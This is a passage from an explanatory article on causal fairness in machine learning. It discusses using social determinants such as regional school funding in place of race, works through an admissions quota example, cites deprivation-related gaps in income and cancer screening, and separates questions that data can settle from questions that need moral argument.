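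A card could help an analyst's warning reach the manager who makes the decision. But Zanna and colleagues have not tested whether it does, and they give no general rule for which alternative graphs to consider. They also warn that institutions may play down uncertainty when they want to use a system and emphasise it when they want to avoid fixing one.

### Region and schooling instead of race

Other researchers doubt that a graph should start from the protected attribute. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2026, first posted in 2025), Tang, London and colleagues argue that it should include the conditions in which people live. They define a social determinant as a feature of a place, institution or policy that varies largely because of social forces, such as how governments distribute money. If the feature is an average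 over people, the boundaries that determine who is included must not depend on those people's characteristics.

School funding per pupil qualifies. An applicant's race does not, because it belongs to a person. A zip code does not qualify either, because it is only a label for an area whose schools a government can improve.

In most causal fairness models, neighbourhood is absent or appears as an effect of a person's race. Tang and colleagues object that one resident's race does not cause the local air pollution or school budget. They locate the unfairness in the institutions that set those conditions, and ask what would happen if the conditions changed. A legislature can raise school funding, so this question avoids the dispute over what it would mean to change someone's race.

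They support the argument with a model of college admissions in which preparation depends only on region. Suppose a poor region has 200 minority and 300 majority applicants, and a rich region has 100 and 600. In both groups, 10% of applicants from the poor region and 50% from the rich region score above 80. A college reserves 100 of its 400 places for minority applicants, matching their share of all applicants. Only 70 minority applicants score above 80, so the college also admits 30 with lower scores. Meanwhile, 330 majority applicants with scores above 80 compete for 300 places. A majority applicant from the poor region can therefore need a higher score to be admitted than a minority applicant from the rich region.

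Tang and colleagues argue that this harm becomes more likely as the regions become more equal. With one cut-off per group, the example suggests the opposite. If 30% of applicants in each region scored above 80, the two cut-offs would be the same. A larger quota would still disadvantage majority applicants from the poor region, but unequal preparation would widen the gap between the cut-offs.

Their evidence that race and sex leave out a lot is stronger. In California's 2023 census data, the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. Some of that gap may exist because people with more money move to better-off areas. In a US hospital network, white women in poor areas had their first breast cancer screening on average more than three years later than white women in rich areas, although the same guideline applied to both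 groups. In a simulation of 10,000 screenings in a poor region, screening women for the first time at the ages usual in the rich region raised early detections from 1,367 to 1,461.

The approach needs data that fairness researchers often lack or discard. The Adult dataset has no addresses, and a popular package for preparing newer census data drops them for nearly every task. Tang and colleagues suggest keeping exact addresses in restricted storage and giving modellers only privacy-protected measures, such as local deprivation or access to clinics. Auditors could then compare predictions across levels of deprivation and track the gaps over time.

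A causal analysis must also account for loops, since people and their neighbourhoods shape each other, and for the effect one person's higher income can have on the neighbours, which standard models rule out. Experiments can help with some of this. Tang and colleagues cite a trial that assigned housing opportunities at random and found that moving improved people's physical health. Their admissions model also leaves out discrimination within a region or school, which an audit of regions alone would miss.

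### What evidence can settle

Zanna and colleagues distinguish doubts about the causal graph from disagreement over which paths are acceptable. The table shows this distinction for a bank that considers neighbourhood and income.

| Question | What could help answer it |
|---|---|
| Does neighbourhood affect income, or income neighbourhood? | Records over time, or an experiment with housing |
| Does family wealth influence both? | Measuring family wealth, or calculating bounds |
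| Who never applied for a loan? | A survey of the wider population |
| What would this applicant have earned in another group? | Assumptions only, since nobody can observe it |
| May the bank count income that depends on local schools? | Law and moral argument |

In Kareem and Çeliktaş's study, two experts labelled a credit graph independently. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their agreement was 0.81 on which arrows exist and 0.74 on which are acceptable. Two people are too few to show that the second question is harder. The researchers resolved both kinds of disagreement by consulting regulators' guidance and earlier research, although more data could have helped only with disagreements about which arrows exist.

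Russell and colleagues' method can treat both kinds alike. In one of their examples, a strict meritocrat thinks a university should count hours of study without adjusting them, even if race influences who has to take a job. The method can add that view as another causal model and seek a predictor that nearly satisfies everyone. This may be a workable compromise, but new data can show only how much race affects study hours, not whether the meritocrat is right to ignore that effect.
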